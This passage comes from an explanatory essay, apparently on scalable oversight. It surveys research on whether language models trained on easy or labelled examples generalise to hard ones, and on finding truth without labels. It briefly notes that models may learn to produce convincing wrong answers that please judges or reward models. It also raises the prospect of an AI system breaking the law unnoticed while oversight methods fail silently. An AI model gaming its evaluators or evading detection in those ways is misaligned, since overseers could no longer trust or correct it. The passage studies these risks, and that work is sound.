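Experiments with language models give more reason for optimism. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that learn from easy questions do well on hard ones. They used school and university science questions, general-knowledge questions that combine several facts, and mathematical word problems, sorted by difficulty in seven ways, including school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. The main model, Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, learned either from eight to ten worked examples in its prompt or from further training on 160 examples.

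For each measure of difficulty, the researchers compared accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, after hard examples and with no examples. They then calculated

share of the gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none).

Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones. The easy examples then produce 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do. In the experiments, this share was usually between 70% and 100%.

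Training on easy examples can be better than training on hard ones when the hard ones are expensive or their labels are unreliable. In a test on high-school and college science questions, training on easy examples gave better results when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

The benefit shrank when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On college questions, examples from 8th-grade science recovered 74% of the performance gap, and examples from 3rd-grade science recovered 57%.

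Hase and colleagues think the easy examples brought out knowledge that the models already had. Language models are trained on a great deal of advanced science before they are given such examples, so only the last stage of their training excluded the hard cases. The researchers also could not rule out that the training data included the test questions and answers. They could test only on questions that people had answered, so the results may not extend to unsolved scientific problems.

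### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a less favourable result by measuring difficulty differently. They collected the results of thousands of language models on six sets of questions and estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty β for each question, using a formula from educational testing:

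probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

They divided each set into ten difficulty levels, trained models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap widened, and accuracy was sometimes lower than before this training. This happened whether models were trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones or the reverse. The pattern was similar across seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

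The two studies partly answer different questions. Kordi and colleagues found that difficulty for models has little to do with most measures of difficulty for people, so their hardest level may include questions that people find easy. The results of Hase and colleagues are therefore more relevant to the worry that people can't label the hard cases, while those of Kordi and colleagues matter more if the worry is that a model will fail on cases unlike those it has mastered. Kordi and colleagues also used models that had already been trained to follow instructions, so easy examples may have had less hidden knowledge to bring out.

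Results from reinforcement learning are also mixed. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a model trained on the easiest of five levels of problems solved 97.5% of new problems at that level but only 32.5% at the hardest. Some drop is expected because the hardest problems are harder for any model, so comparing models trained on different levels is more informative. Models trained on the two hardest levels did better at every level than those trained on the three easier ones.

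*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares a change in difficulty with a change in form. With nearly all the training methods it covers, models trained only on easier problems improved on harder problems of the same form. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, worked best. When the form changed, the benefit was close to zero or negative. Training may therefore carry over better to a harder case that is otherwise similar than to an equally hard case that looks different.

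### Reasoning models trained on checkable problems

Many current reasoning models learn partly from mathematical problems with known answers. A simple program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and rewards the model if they match. Conversation has no known answers to check against, so developers usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which responses people would prefer.

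*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using the same 4-billion-parameter starting model and 5,000 training prompts for each. The table shows scores in per cent. Another language model judged the responses in the conversation tests.

| Training prompts | Source of reward | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
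|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many fields | Answer check | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on checkable maths raised the coding score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. It also greatly improved conversation, but much less than training on conversation did. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions did not close the gap, scoring 30.3% and 65.0% on the two conversation tests.

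Both the prompts and the reward contributed to the gap. Switching to the reward model on maths prompts improved conversation only slightly, probably because answers to a maths problem differ in few important ways besides correctness. The same switch added 12.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 when the prompts were questions from many fields.

Learning also carried over in the opposite direction. The model trained only on conversation was never given a correct answer to a maths problem, yet it scored almost as well on maths as the model trained on maths. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correct reasoning.

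These results don't show how well a model answers questions that nobody can check. The conversation tests measure which response a judge prefers, and a judge can prefer a wrong answer that sounds convincing. The reward model also learned from human preferences, so part of its advantage may come from training the model to write what such judges like.

### Finding the truth without labels

Some researchers try to do without labels for the hard cases. A language model may already represent which statements are true, in which case the task is to extract that information. One method looks for true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. This is similar to Christiano's consistency checks.

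In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), this method reached 80% accuracy on a task where human annotators reached 60%. Training on the correct labels did not improve on this. The method failed on a task designed to be impossible for it, where the "better" of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun. That preference was unrelated to the model's concept of a good poem, so consistency could not reveal it. This resembles Taylor's third situation, where the available tests do not single out the concept the designer has in mind.

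*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether unsupervised elicitation methods find truth or only the distinction most salient to the model. The researchers took pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems and added a character who agreed with one solution, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to identify which political statements were factually correct, the labels from almost all the methods matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

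They also tested easy-to-hard learning with a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. They trained it only on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time, compared with 67% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 50% for guessing. The label-free methods trained on the commands themselves, and none exceeded 75% when at least 99% of those commands were safe. Learning from an easy task can therefore carry over to a very different task, but how well it does so depends heavily on the model.

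A third test mixed maths problems with political value judgements that have no objectively correct answer. The methods' confidence was about the same on both, though it should have been high on the maths problems and low on the value judgements. Combining label-free methods with easy-to-hard learning helped in some tests but not others.

Canavan and colleagues could measure all these failures because they had the correct labels. Nobody would have those labels in the applications they have in mind, such as detecting an AI system that breaks the law in ways people would not notice. A method could then keep failing without anyone knowing until it caused serious harm.
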